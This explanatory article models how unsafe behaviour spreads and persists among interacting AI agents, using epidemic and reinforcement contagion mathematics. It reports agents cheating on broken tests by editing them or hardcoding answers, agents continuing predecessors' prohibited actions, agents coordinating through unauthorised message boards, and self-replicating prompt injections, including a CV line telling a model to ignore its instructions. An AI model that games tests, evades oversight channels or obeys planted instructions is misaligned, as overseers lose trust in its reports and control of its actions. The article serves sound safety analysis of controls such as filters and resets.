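# Hysteresis in the spread of misbehaviour among interacting AI agents

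## What does it mean for misbehaviour to spread between AI agents?

Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's present state on its past. Among interacting AI agents, it would mean that unsafe behaviour, once it has spread, persists under conditions too weak to have started it, so reversing the change that let it spread would not reverse the spread. Physicists and epidemiologists have worked out which kinds of contagion behave like this. Whether their results apply to AI agents depends on what passes from one agent to another and how many exposures it takes for an agent to pick it up.

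### Agents and the channels between them

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal set by a person. Agents that coordinate or adapt to one another's behaviour form a multi-agent system. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, lists "propagation and contagion" among the ways such systems fail, meaning that an error, a wrong belief or a malicious instruction passes from one agent to another.

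The language model inside an agent normally stays fixed while the agent works, but the agent's context changes from step to step. The context is the text that the model reads before it produces the next action. It includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools the agent has used. Any text added to the context can change what the agent does. Another agent can add text by sending a message, editing a file that both agents open, posting to a shared service, or altering a web page or database that a tool will later read.

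Gradient Institute describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and had recently been corrupted. They all started trying to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them it had never existed.

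Some channels between agents are unplanned. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 public set-ups for running and testing agents, prompted by reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. One set-up, mini-SWE-agent, ran each agent in its own container, an isolated computing environment, but connected the containers to a common network. The researchers started a small service in one container and read its contents from another. The same attempt failed in Harbor, which gave each run a separate network. None of these probes involved a language model, so they show that a path was open but do not test whether an agent would find it.

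An agent that currently shows the unsafe behaviour is *affected*, and an agent that does not is *clean*. The *prevalence*, written ρ, is the fraction of agents affected at a given time. A clean agent can become affected by originating the behaviour itself or by adopting it from another agent. Wu and colleagues built 20 test scenarios to compare the two. On ordinary tasks, the four model set-ups in their main comparison carried out the prohibited action 0–5% of the time. When the same models received a half-finished piece of work in which a predecessor was about to take that action, and were told only to continue, they carried it out 40–95% of the time.

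For misbehaviour to be contagious, an agent that adopts it must also pass it on, but the 20 scenarios stop after one handover. Wu and colleagues therefore present the epidemic as a proposed explanation, and a self-sustaining outbreak has yet to be demonstrated.

### Copied payloads and imitated policies

Misbehaviour may spread as a piece of text. A *copied payload* is text that instructs its reader to do something and to repeat the text to others. It relies on prompt injection, in which a language model treats material it was only supposed to process as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and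 the model may do so. This is an *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

Language models have this weakness because they predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text they are given, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions or can label outside material as data, but David C doubts that such measures will ever fully remove the weakness.

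An injection becomes contagious when the planted line also tells the agent to copy the line into whatever it writes next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites two earlier demonstrations. Morris II used self-replicating prompts to produce worm-like cascades in generative AI applications, and Prompt Infection passed malicious instructions directly from one language model to another.

An *imitated policy* spreads without any such instruction. A policy here is a way of acting, such as faking the result whenever a test is broken, and an agent adopts it because its peers follow it. The best evidence so far comes from a randomised experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), which put 1,260 agents into teams of three. Each agent got a short programming task with five automatic tests, the last of which contradicted the written specification.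 For example, one task asked for a function that recognises leap years, and its fifth test wrongly expected 1900 to be one. An agent could pass the fifth test only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by writing the expected wrong answer into the code.

Each team also had a fourth member that the researchers controlled. In some teams it said in the chat that it had cheated and that everyone did so with broken tests. In others it said that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report, and in the rest it stayed silent. When it stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. This rose to 66.2% when it said it had cheated and fell to 55.7% when it said it had left the test failing.

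These averages hide large differences between the seven models. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never opened the peer's message. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate was 78.3% with a silent peer, 98.3% after the confession and 45.0% after the honest message. Kimi K3 cheated slightly less after the confession than with a silent peer, so the effect was far from universal even among models whose cheating rates varied.

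The confession contained no request to cheat, and every agent on a team had a different task, so there was no solution to copy. The agents picked up the practice of cheating and a justification for it. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that heard the confession described cheating as normal, some citing "the team norm", compared with 3.4% of those with a silent peer. As with the inherited plans, though, the experiment shows a single step of transmission, from the scripted peer to its teammates. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything in the chat, and Ozer and colleagues found no clear contagion among the unscripted agents.

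An agent can imitate others even if none of them has confessed to misbehaving. In the simulations in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns which of two opinions each of the others supports. It receives no argument for either opinion, but still tends to side with the majority.

Repeated exposure may affect the spread of payloads and policies differently. An agent that resists a planted instruction once might be about as likely to follow the next copy as it was the first. An agent that sees three colleagues cheat learns something about what is normal that it could not learn from seeing one. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) uses the standard terms for this difference. A *simple contagion* can pass in a single interaction,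 while a *complex contagion* requires reinforcement from several peers. Experiments are needed to show whether every payload is simple and every policy complex.

### The simplest contagion model

A standard mathematical model of simple contagion is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, which the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) sets out. In this model, individuals can move from clean to affected and back any number of times. This suits AI agents better than a model of measles, in which recovery brings immunity, because an agent that corrects itself, or that an operator resets, still runs on the same language model and has acquired no lasting immunity.

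The model is *fully connected*: every agent can meet every other equally often, so the prevalence alone determines what happens next. Physicists call this a mean-field model. It has two rates:

- Affected agents become clean at the recovery rate, whether through self-correction or outside reset. Setting this rate to 1 makes the unit of time the average period for which an agent stays affected.
- A clean agent becomes affected at a rate βρ, where β is the transmission rate. Twice as many affected agents mean twice the risk, and no more than twice.

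Clean agents make up a fraction 1 − ρ of the population, so new cases appear at the rate βρ(1 − ρ), while recoveries remove cases at the rate ρ. The prevalence therefore changes as

dρ/dt = βρ(1 − ρ) − ρ.

Suppose first that only a handful of agents are affected. Then 1 − ρ is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dρ/dt ≈ (β − 1)ρ. The number of affected agents grows exponentially if β is above the threshold of 1 and shrinks if β is below it.

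Counting cases gives the same result. The *reproduction number* is the average number of agents that one affected agent turns in an otherwise clean population. An affected agent turns others at the rate β and stays affected for one unit of time on average, so its reproduction number is β. (With a recovery rate μ other than 1, it would be β/μ.) An outbreak grows when the reproduction number is above 1. In Wu and colleagues' version, the reproduction number for identical agents is the average number of handovers an affected agent makes before it recovers, multiplied by the probability that each recipient adopts the behaviour. Four handovers with a 40% chance of adoption would give 1.6. Their 20 scenarios provide information only about the adoption probability. The number of handovers must be measured in a running deployment, so the 40–95% figures alone don't give a reproduction number.

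Growth slows as the outbreak uses up clean agents. At prevalence ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ of an affected agent's contacts are still clean, and each case turns β(1 − ρ) others on average. The outbreak levels off when this equals 1, which gives the long-run prevalence

ρ = 1 − 1/β.

When β = 2, the formula gives a prevalence of one half. If 1% of agents are affected, new cases appear at a rate of 0.0198 and recoveries at 0.01, so the prevalence rises. If 90% are affected, new cases appear at 0.18 and recoveries at 0.9, so the prevalence falls. From any starting level other than zero, the population ends up half affected.

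With β = 0.9, the equation becomes dρ/dt = −ρ(0.1 + 0.9ρ). The right-hand side is negative for every prevalence above zero, so the outbreak dies out whether it begins with one agent in a hundred or with all of them.

The fully clean population is an *absorbing state*, which the dynamics can enter but not leave, because there is nobody to catch the behaviour from. *Epidemic extinction in a generalized susceptible-infected-susceptible model* (2016) notes that this holds however many affected contacts a clean individual must meet at once to become affected. It holds only if no agent starts misbehaving on its own. The equation describes the average in very large populations. In a small one, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out, a chance run of recoveries can end an outbreak even when β is above 1.

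### Continuous transitions, jumps and hysteresis

Long-run prevalence is small just above the threshold and rises with transmission, from about 1% at β = 1.01 to 9% at β = 1.1 and 33% at β = 1.5. This is a *continuous transition*, meaning that prevalence grows from zero as transmission passes the threshold. In a *discontinuous*, or first-order, transition, long-run prevalence jumps, so a very small increase in transmission takes the population from clean to heavily affected.

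The simple model has no hysteresis. An operator could raise β slowly from 0.9 to 2 and then lower it again, introducing a few affected agents at each step and waiting for the prevalence to settle. At β = 1.5, a third of the agents would be affected both on the way up and on the way down. The outbreak would also begin and end at the same value, β = 1.

This test requires waiting because misbehaviour can take a long time to die out. If half the agents are affected and β drops to 0.9, about 11% are still affected after five units of time, and the prevalence reaches 1% only after 23 units. For agents that stay affected for ten minutes on average, that is nearly four hours. An operator who checked too early might conclude that the outbreak could persist without its original cause, when it was only declining slowly. Researchers in some fields call such lags hysteresis. Here the term refers only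 to a dependence on the past that remains after the population has had time to settle.

Agar, the seaweed jelly used in desserts and laboratory dishes, shows the effect. According to *Structural Diversity in Galactans From Red Seaweeds*, a 1.5% solution of agarose, the part of agar that gels, commonly sets between 32 and 43 °C, but the gel typically melts only above 85 °C. At 60 °C it is therefore still liquid if it has cooled from boiling, but still solid if it has warmed from the refrigerator.

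A contagion can show hysteresis, as agar does, only if the clean and the affected population are both stable at the same transmission rate. In *Critical behaviors in contagion dynamics*, Böttcher, Nagler and Herrmann (2018) showed for a general family of well-mixed models that a contagion that needs only one contact to spread has the continuous transition just described, but one that needs two or more can have abrupt transitions and hysteresis.

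### Four ways to remove a failure mode

An operator who has "removed the failure mode" may have done any of four things, and whether the population then becomes free of misbehaviour depends on which.

The operator may have removed the original source of the misbehaviour, for example by deleting the web page that held the first injection or shutting down the agent that first cheated. This does not change the transmission rate or the other agents that are already affected.

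Partly lowering transmission means reducing β to a smaller value above zero. A filter that catches most injections does this, as does training that makes agents less likely to follow their peers.

Stopping transmission entirely means setting β to zero, so that no affected agent can make a clean one misbehave by any route. Closing the team chat does not guarantee this. In the mini-SWE-agent set-up, agents without a chat would still have shared a network.

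Resetting affected agents changes the prevalence but not β. The operator ends their sessions and restarts them with a fresh context, either all at once or as monitoring identifies them. A reset clears an agent's context, but not what it has already written to files that other agents will read.

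## When does lowering transmission fail to clean an affected population?

In the SIS model, an operator can always end an outbreak by lowering the transmission rate β below 1, because two affected agents pose exactly twice the risk to an unaffected agent that one does. If two together pose more than twice the risk, an outbreak can survive with β below 1, and ending it may require a much lower β than preventing it would have.

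### A term for reinforcement

Reinforcement adds one term to the equation:

dρ/dt = −ρ + βρ(1 − ρ) + γρ²(1 − ρ).

The first two terms are those of the SIS model. The new term covers meetings between one clean agent and two affected agents, and γ is the extra transmission that these meetings cause. If agents work in threads of three and mix at random, both of a clean agent's partners are affected with probability ρ², which is 1 in 10,000 at a prevalence of 1% and 1 in 4 at 50%. Reinforcement therefore has little effect at the start of an outbreak but a large effect once many agents are affected.

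Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018) derived this equation in *Simplicial models of social contagion* to describe how people adopt norms and behaviours. In their model, individuals have links to one another and also belong to groups of three. A clean member of a group can pick up the behaviour from each affected member separately, and if both of the others are affected, there is an additional chance that they pass it on jointly. β is the transmission rate per link, multiplied by the average number of links and divided by the recovery rate. γ is the joint transmission rate per group, multiplied by the average number of groups and divided by the recovery rate, so it depends on both how many groups an agent belongs to and how the agent responds when the other two members are affected.

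Whether a group produces reinforcement depends on how many affected members it takes to affect a clean one. *The effect of heterogeneity on hypergraph contagion models* (Landry and Restrepo, 2020) compared two rules for groups of three on hypergraphs, which are networks whose connections can join more than two members. Under one rule, a clean member was at risk from the group only if both of the others were affected, and with enough of this group transmission the clean and the affected population could both be stable. Under the other rule, a single affected member was enough, and the paper found no range in which both were stable. By the same reasoning, a team chat in which one bad message can turn any reader is a simple contagion, even if the chat has many readers.

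### The two thresholds

To find the long-run prevalence, it helps to take out a factor of ρ:

dρ/dt = ρ[(β + γρ)(1 − ρ) − 1].

The product (β + γρ)(1 − ρ) is the average number of agents that each affected agent converts when the prevalence is ρ. As prevalence rises, the first factor increases because reinforcement becomes more common, while the second decreases because clean agents become scarcer. The outbreak grows while the product is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

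In an almost clean population, the product is β. A few affected agents can therefore start an outbreak only if β is above 1, as in the SIS model. This *onset threshold* does not depend on γ, because two affected agents almost never meet the same clean agent when affected agents are rare. For the same reason, the reproduction number is still β, so a researcher who places one compromised agent among clean ones and counts how many it turns can measure β but not γ.

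The prevalence can stay constant at zero or at any value for which the product equals 1. Such values are called fixed points. Multiplying out the second condition gives

γρ² − (γ − β)ρ + (1 − β) = 0,

which has the solutions

ρ = [γ − β ± √((β + γ)² − 4γ)] / 2γ.

The square root is a real number only if β + γ is at least 2√γ. An affected population can therefore sustain itself only if

β ≥ 2√γ − γ.

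This is the *persistence threshold*. Below it, each affected agent turns fewer than one other at every prevalence, and any outbreak dies out.

The two solutions coincide at the persistence threshold, where prevalence is 1 − 1/√γ, which is positive only if γ is above 1. When γ is 1 or less, no outbreak survives below β = 1, and prevalence grows continuously from zero as β rises above 1. Reinforcement then makes outbreaks larger without changing the value of β at which they begin or end. When γ is above 1, the persistence threshold is (√γ − 1)² below the onset threshold, and the transition is discontinuous.

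The transmission rates between the thresholds are the *bistable range*, where the equation has two positive fixed points. The lower one is the *tipping prevalence*. Prevalence falls to zero if it starts below this point, and settles at the upper fixed point, the level of an established outbreak, if it starts above.

### An example with γ = 2.25

With γ = 2.25, the persistence threshold is 2 × 1.5 − 2.25 = 0.75, so the bistable range runs from 0.75 to 1.

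Suppose an operator starts with a clean population at β = 0.7 and raises β slowly, introducing a few affected agents at each step. The misbehaviour dies out each time until β reaches 1. Just above 1, its prevalence jumps from zero to 56%.

The operator now lowers β again. At β = 0.8, prevalence stays at 44%, although no introduction could take hold at that value while β was rising. Each affected agent turns exactly one other, since (0.8 + 2.25 × 0.444) × 0.556 = 1. The outbreak survives because it is already large enough for clean agents to keep meeting affected agents in pairs. It collapses only when β drops below 0.75, after prevalence has fallen to 33%.

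At β = 0.8 the operator could also end the outbreak by resetting agents. To bring prevalence from 44% to below the tipping prevalence of 20%, the operator would have to reset more than 55% of the affected agents at once. Resetting only half would leave 22% of the population affected. Each of those agents turns 1.01 others on average, so the outbreak would slowly grow back to 44%.

The required reset depends heavily on β:

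| Transmission rate β | Tipping prevalence | Prevalence of an established outbreak | Share of affected agents to reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | none | outbreak collapses | none |
| 0.76 | 28% | 39% | 28% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 4% | 54% | 92% |
| 1.05 | 0% | 57% | all |

Just below the persistence threshold, prevalence still collapses, but very slowly. If an operator lowers β to 0.74 when 44% of agents are affected, prevalence takes about 78 units of time to reach 1%, or 13 hours if agents stay affected for ten minutes on average. The decline is slow because, at a prevalence of about one third, each affected agent still turns an average of 0.993 others. Lowering β to 0.5 instead would bring prevalence to 1% in two hours.

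These calculations assume that everyone mixes with everyone. Iacopini and colleagues tested how much the results depend on this assumption by simulating 2,000 individuals with about 20 links and 6 groups each, placed at random. The transition was continuous with γ = 0.8, but with γ = 2.5 there was a bistable range in which outbreaks starting with 1% of individuals died out and those starting with 40% survived. At β = 0.75 the formula gives a tipping prevalence of 20%, which accurately separated the simulated outbreaks that died out from those that lasted. They also ran the model on contact patterns recorded in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school, and found hysteresis in all four with γ = 2 but not with γ = 0.8.

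The form of the reinforcement seems to matter little. Assis and Copelli (2009), in *Discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions in a nonlinearly pulse-coupled excitable lattice model*, used a transmission rate that grows exponentially with the number of affected neighbours, and made individuals temporarily immune after infection. The transition was again continuous when reinforcement was weak, but became a jump with hysteresis when it was strong.

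All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers chose the rule of contagion, so it supports the mathematics but cannot show that any real population follows that rule. In their review *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2024), Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno say that such models have been tested little against data or experiments, even for people.

### Backward bifurcation in epidemiology

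Epidemiologists call the same problem in models of infectious disease a *backward bifurcation*. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a model's fixed points as one of its parameters varies. In the usual forward kind, a low level of disease appears once the reproduction number passes 1. In the backward kind, an unstable fixed point with disease, like the tipping prevalence, already exists when the reproduction number is slightly below 1. There is often a stable fixed point at a higher level of disease.

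Lowering transmission can fail to clean an affected population when there is a backward bifurcation, which Dushoff, Huang and Castillo-Chavez explain in *Backwards bifurcations and catastrophe in simple models of fatal diseases*. A spreading disease normally slows down as it uses up the people it could infect. A backward bifurcation requires another effect that outweighs this one, so that the disease spreads more easily as it becomes more common. In their model, which is based on work on HIV/AIDS, that effect comes from deaths, which shrink the population while the survivors keep up the same rate of contact. This can raise the rate at which the disease reproduces.

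Their test is whether the disease can invade when the reproduction number is exactly 1. In the reinforcement model, setting β = 1 gives

dρ/dt = ρ²(γ − 1 − γρ).

For small ρ, this is positive if γ is above 1 and negative if γ is below 1. The condition is the same one the fixed points gave, and it arises because the gain from reinforcement cancels the loss of clean agents at γ = 1.

The reproduction number describes what happens when a population is nearly clean. In *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, van den Driessche and Watmough prove for a broad class of models that a disease-free population is stable against small introductions of the disease when this number is below 1. Their result does not rule out a second stable state in which the disease is common. They had already found such a state in an SIS model with a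 varying contact rate, in *A simple SIS epidemic model with a backward bifurcation* (2000).

In *A simple vaccination model with multiple endemic states*, Kribs and Velasco-Hernandez (2000) found that vaccination may not control a disease even when it lowers the reproduction number below 1, and that a large initial number of infected people can still make infections rise suddenly to a high level. In an illustrative diagram in *Backward bifurcation and hysteresis in models of recurrent tuberculosis*, the disease persists until the reproduction number falls to 0.53.

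### Filters that act on every contact

In the example, the operator lowered β and left γ alone. Training would do this if it made agents better at refusing a single peer but no better at resisting a group. Many other measures weaken both kinds of transmission. For example, a filter that blocks one in ten meetings, whether the clean agent faces one affected agent or two, multiplies both β and γ by 0.9.

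Suppose more generally that the filter lets through a fraction s of all meetings. A new outbreak cannot start if sβ is below 1. An established one collapses if sβ + sγ is less than 2√(sγ), which rearranges to

s < 4γ / (β + γ)².

The lecture notes *Epidemic Models* derive an equivalent condition for a disease whose contact rate rises with the number infected. In their model, a single reproduction number multiplies both kinds of transmission. If γ is twice β, the disease persists until that number falls below 8/9.

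In a population with β = 1.1 and γ = 2.25, an outbreak settles at 59% of agents affected. A filter in place from the beginning would have prevented it by blocking just over 9% of meetings, since 1.1 × 0.909 = 1. Ending the outbreak once it has settled requires blocking about 20%, because s, the share of meetings the filter lets through, must fall below 9/3.35² = 0.802. A 10% cut would have been enough to prevent the outbreak, but if it is introduced afterwards, half of the agents stay affected.

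Faster recovery has the same effect as a filter. Both β and γ are measured relative to the recovery rate, so doubling that rate halves both. In this example, affected agents would have to recover 25% faster to end the outbreak, but recovering just over 10% faster would have prevented it. This applies to monitoring that continuously finds and resets affected agents, not to a single mass reset.

The amount of blocking needed also depends on how the filter works. If it inspects messages one at a time, a clean agent faces joint pressure only when both messages get through. A filter that passes a fraction s of messages therefore multiplies β by s but γ by s². The outbreak collapses when s is below (2√γ − β)/γ, which is 0.844 here, so blocking about 16% of messages is enough, compared with 20% when the filter blocks whole meetings. Ending an outbreak still takes more blocking than preventing one,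 but the difference is smaller than with whole meetings.

### Contagions that need two affected agents

When γ is above 4, the persistence threshold 2√γ − γ is negative. The transmission rate β cannot be negative, so lowering it alone never ends an established outbreak. Meetings with pairs of affected agents sustain the outbreak even when single contacts transmit nothing.

With β = 0, the model becomes what mathematicians call the *quadratic contact process*, in which a clean individual becomes affected only by meeting two affected ones together. Bessonov and Durrett (2013), in *Phase transitions for a planar quadratic contact process*, give its fully connected equation:

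dρ/dt = −ρ + γρ²(1 − ρ).

An affected population can sustain itself once γ reaches 4. The two positive fixed points are then

ρ = ½[1 ± √(1 − 4/γ)].

At γ = 4.5, the tipping prevalence is one third and an established outbreak settles at two thirds. The clean population is stable at any value of γ, so this contagion has no onset threshold. The tipping prevalence shrinks towards zero as γ grows but never reaches it. Even at γ = 100, an outbreak that affects fewer than 1% of agents dies out.

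*Phase transitions and stability of dynamical processes on hypergraphs* (2020) makes a related claim about social contagion in general, that a continuous transition requires some transmission between pairs of individuals. If every adoption needs several affected peers, a few affected individuals can never start an outbreak, so prevalence cannot grow gradually from zero.

A slightly different rule leads to the same result. In *Slow activity decay in excitable models with discontinuous phase transitions*, Lorenzoni, Ódor and colleagues (2026) studied individuals who each have four neighbours and become affected only if at least two of those neighbours are affected. In the version without spatial structure, an affected state first appears at a transmission rate of about 2.12, with a prevalence of 37%. At high transmission rates, the tipping prevalence is roughly one third divided by the rate,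 so it falls as the rate rises but stays above zero. At a rate of 100, it is about a third of one percent.

An outbreak of this kind begins only if many agents are compromised at once, for example by reading the same planted instruction or starting from the same faulty template. An operator could therefore test the population with single compromised agents for months and see the misbehaviour die out every time. A filter that weakens joint exposure would still work against such an outbreak. At γ = 4.5, blocking just over 11% of joint exposures brings γ below 4 and ends the outbreak.

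### The four removals in this model

In the bistable range, whether removing the original source ends the outbreak depends on how far the behaviour has already spread. Suppose that β is 0.8, γ is 2.25, and a web page with a planted instruction has made 25% of the agents misbehave by the time an operator deletes it. That is above the tipping prevalence of 20%, so the outbreak still grows to 44%. If the page had affected only 15%, the outbreak would have died out. Deleting the page therefore works only if the operator does it before prevalence reaches 20%.

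A partial cut in transmission clears an affected population by itself only if it takes the population below the persistence threshold, but a smaller cut can still make a reset more effective. In the population with β = 1.1 and γ = 2.25, a reset that leaves even one agent affected does not last, because the outbreak grows back. A filter that blocks 15% of all meetings still leaves 43% of agents affected, but it raises the tipping prevalence from zero to 8%. The operator can then end the outbreak by resetting about 82% of the affected agents. The filter has to come before the reset, or the outbreak will grow back before the filter is in place.

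Stopping transmission entirely means setting both β and γ to zero. Only the recovery term remains, so prevalence falls exponentially from any starting level. From 56% it reaches 1% in about four units of time, or 40 minutes if agents stay affected for ten minutes on average. Prevalence falls this way whether the transition is continuous or discontinuous, and the only requirement is that agents recover at some positive rate.

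If agents never recover, the −ρ term disappears and the rest of the equation can't be negative, so prevalence never falls. It stays where it is if the operator stops all transmission, and rises towards 100% if any single-contact transmission continues. Varghese and Durrett (2013), in *Phase Transitions in the Quadratic Contact Process on Complex Networks*, note that without recovery the occupied sites in their model stay occupied forever. The same is true of the SIS model, which has no hysteresis. So if an operator stops all transmission and prevalence doesn't change, this shows that agents aren't recovering, but not whether reinforcement is present.

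In the bistable range, a mass reset succeeds if it lowers prevalence below the tipping level. When transmission is above the onset threshold, the reset must reach every affected agent, and the population then stays clean only until another affected agent arrives.

### Other routes to a jump

Hysteresis may also separate a mild outbreak from a severe one. *Social contagion models on hypergraphs* (Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and Moreno, 2019) describes a model in which a group influences its members only once a critical share of them have adopted the behaviour. One example combines ordinary contacts with a single group that contains everyone. Suppose β is 1.5 and, once half of all agents cheat, the rest see cheating as normal and adopt it at an extra rate of 0.5. An outbreak that begins small settles at 33%, the SIS value, because it never triggers the group effect, while one that begins above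 half settles at 58%. Resetting enough agents to end the severe state would still leave a third of the population misbehaving.

Two behaviours can produce a jump even if each spreads through single contacts, provided that they slow each other's recovery. Imagine that some agents fake test results and others delete log entries, and that monitoring takes longer to catch an agent that does both. Let each behaviour have the transmission rate β. An agent with one behaviour loses it at rate 1, and an agent with both loses each at a lower rate m. If the two behaviours are equally common, the share of agents with each one settles at

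p = [β − 2m + √(β² − 4m(1 − m))] / 2β.

The transition is discontinuous if m is below one half. With m = 0.2, neither behaviour can take hold from a small start until β passes 1, when each jumps to 60% of agents. Both then persist until β falls below 2√(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8. Physicists call this model the symbiotic contact process, and they use simulations on networks to test how far the fully connected result holds.

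Hysteresis can arise even when only one of the two behaviours influences the other. *Simplicially driven simple contagion* (Lucas, Iacopini and colleagues, 2022) models a disease that spreads through single contacts alongside a risky behaviour, such as not wearing a mask, that spreads through reinforcement. The behaviour makes the disease spread more easily, but the disease has no effect on the behaviour. When the behaviour's effect is strong enough, the disease also shows a discontinuous transition and a bistable range. Among AI agents, a habit of skipping checks on incoming text could affect the spread of a copied payload in the same way. An operator who measured only how the payload passes from agent to agent would find a simple contagion and have no reason to expect hysteresis.

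Replacing affected individuals can have the same result. In their 2024 review, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues describe a model of a school that replaces teachers who fall ill. If the disease spreads fast enough for teachers to infect their students before leaving, their healthy replacements enter the same classrooms and catch it from the students. The policy then backfires, as more and more teachers become infected and carry the disease home. The model shows both a discontinuous transition and hysteresis.

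## What changes when populations are finite and agents also err on their own?

The equations so far leave out chance. In a finite population, a chance run of recoveries eventually ends every outbreak, even in the middle of the bistable range. After that, misbehaviour returns only if an agent misbehaves on its own.

Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, call such long-lasting but impermanent states metastable. In a finite population, hysteresis requires an outbreak to last much longer than the population takes to settle after a change in conditions.

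### How long an outbreak lasts

In *Epidemic extinction in a simplicial susceptible-infected-susceptible model*, Guo, Shen and Chen (2023) estimated this lifetime for the reinforcement model of the previous section. With 1,000 agents, β = 0.8 and γ = 2.25, an established outbreak affects about 444 agents. To end, it has to fall by chance to the tipping prevalence of 200 agents, after which it usually dies out on its own.

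Between those two numbers, new cases outpace recoveries by the ratio (1 − ρ)(β + γρ), so each step down is a step against the odds. Multiplying the ratios for all the steps shows how unlikely the whole descent is. The logarithm of that product is a sum with one term per agent, which in a large population becomes N times an integral. The lifetime therefore grows as

exp(NS), with S = ∫ ln[(1 − ρ)(β + γρ)] dρ,

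where N is the number of agents and the integral runs from the tipping prevalence to the prevalence of an established outbreak. At β = 0.8, S is only about 0.0054, because new cases never outpace recoveries by more than 3.4% in this range. Multiplied by N, however, even a small S can make an enormous difference:

| Transmission rate β | S | Factor for 50 agents | Factor for 1,000 agents | Factor for 10,000 agents |
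|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 1.6 | about 130 |
| 0.80 | 0.0054 | 1.3 | about 220 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 0.90 | 0.028 | 4 | 10¹² | over 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1.00 | 0.060 | 20 | 10²⁶ | over 10¹⁰⁰ |

Just above the persistence threshold of 0.75, outbreaks are short-lived even among thousands of agents. Guo and colleagues found that S grows there as the 3/2 power of the distance from the threshold, so it starts very small.

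To turn these factors into times, we multiply them by a number for which *Demographic stochasticity and extinction in populations with Allee effect* (Méndez, Assaf and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula. The paper studies animal populations that shrink once they become too small, for instance because mates are hard to find. Mathematically, this is the same situation as an outbreak with a tipping prevalence. At β = 0.8 the formula gives about 20 recovery times. If agents stay affected for ten minutes on average, an outbreak lasts about a month among 1,000 agents and around 10²⁰ years among 10,000.

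The estimate is unreliable for small populations. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, it failed when both the population and the transmission rate were small. Méndez and colleagues derive a condition for their models that here requires (1 − β)√N to be much larger than 1. At β = 0.8, this quantity is 6.3 for 1,000 agents but only 1.4 for 50. For a small team, one can instead calculate the mean lifetime exactly by working out how long the outbreak takes to lose each affected agent in turn. With 50 agents, an established outbreak lasts on average 23 recovery times (just under four hours) at β = 0.8 and 102 (17 hours) at β = 1.

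### Small teams and large populations

A team of 50 agents has effectively no hysteresis at β = 0.8. Prevalence takes about four recovery times to settle after a small disturbance, and the outbreak lasts only 23 recovery times. An operator who lowers β to 0.8 and checks the next day will almost certainly find that the outbreak has ended. Among 1,000 agents it would probably still be there a week later, and among 10,000 it would in practice never end. Ending outbreaks in small test teams by lowering transmission is therefore poor evidence that the same change would end one in a large deployment.

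Reinforcement makes these outbreaks fragile for their size. In the simple SIS model, an outbreak with the same 44% prevalence has S = 0.143, which gives a factor of about 1,300 for 50 agents, compared with 1.3 in the bistable range. The simple outbreak has to fall all the way to zero to end, and new cases outpace recoveries by a wider margin as it falls.

Chance can also start an outbreak. In the infinite population at β = 0.8, a single affected agent can never start a lasting outbreak. In a team of 50, it has about a 1 in 60 chance of leading to an outbreak of the established size, which is 22 agents. With 1,000 agents, the chance is less than one in a billion.

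Real populations can be large enough for these lifetimes to matter. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation in which the research organisations METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 participants on the unauthorised message board used by OpenAI's agents. At β = 0.8 and γ = 2.25, an outbreak among that many agents would last about three months. This duration only illustrates the scale, because the investigation did not provide values for β or γ. Experiments are reaching similar sizes. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated societies of 100 to 2,000 agents.

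Splitting a population into isolated parts would shorten its outbreaks. If 1,000 agents worked in 20 isolated teams of 50, with the same β and γ within each team, all 20 would probably be clean within a day. One shared file system or message board could undo this by reconnecting the teams.

The exponential growth with N also depends on everyone mixing with everyone. *Extinction rates of established spatial populations* (2010) studies populations spread out in space. When these have a strong tipping effect, a clean patch can form by chance and expand until the outbreak ends, and the outbreak's lifetime hardly depends on the total population. Lorenzoni and colleagues found another way for an outbreak to end sooner, on a square grid where activation takes two active neighbours. A rectangular cluster that loses an entire outer row can't regain it, because each site in that row now has only one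 active neighbour. The cluster shrinks row by row, and its lifetime grows exponentially with the length of its side rather than with its area.

### Agents that misbehave without exposure

Agents can also start misbehaving on their own, which Wu and colleagues call accidental mutation. Even if this *spontaneous origination* is rare for any one decision, it becomes likely over many decisions. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a million independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one case. Agents that share a prompt or a model version may also go wrong at the same time, which could push prevalence past the tipping point in a single step.

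To include independent origination in the model, let each clean agent become affected on its own at the rate h:

dρ/dt = −ρ + (1 − ρ)(h + βρ + γρ²).

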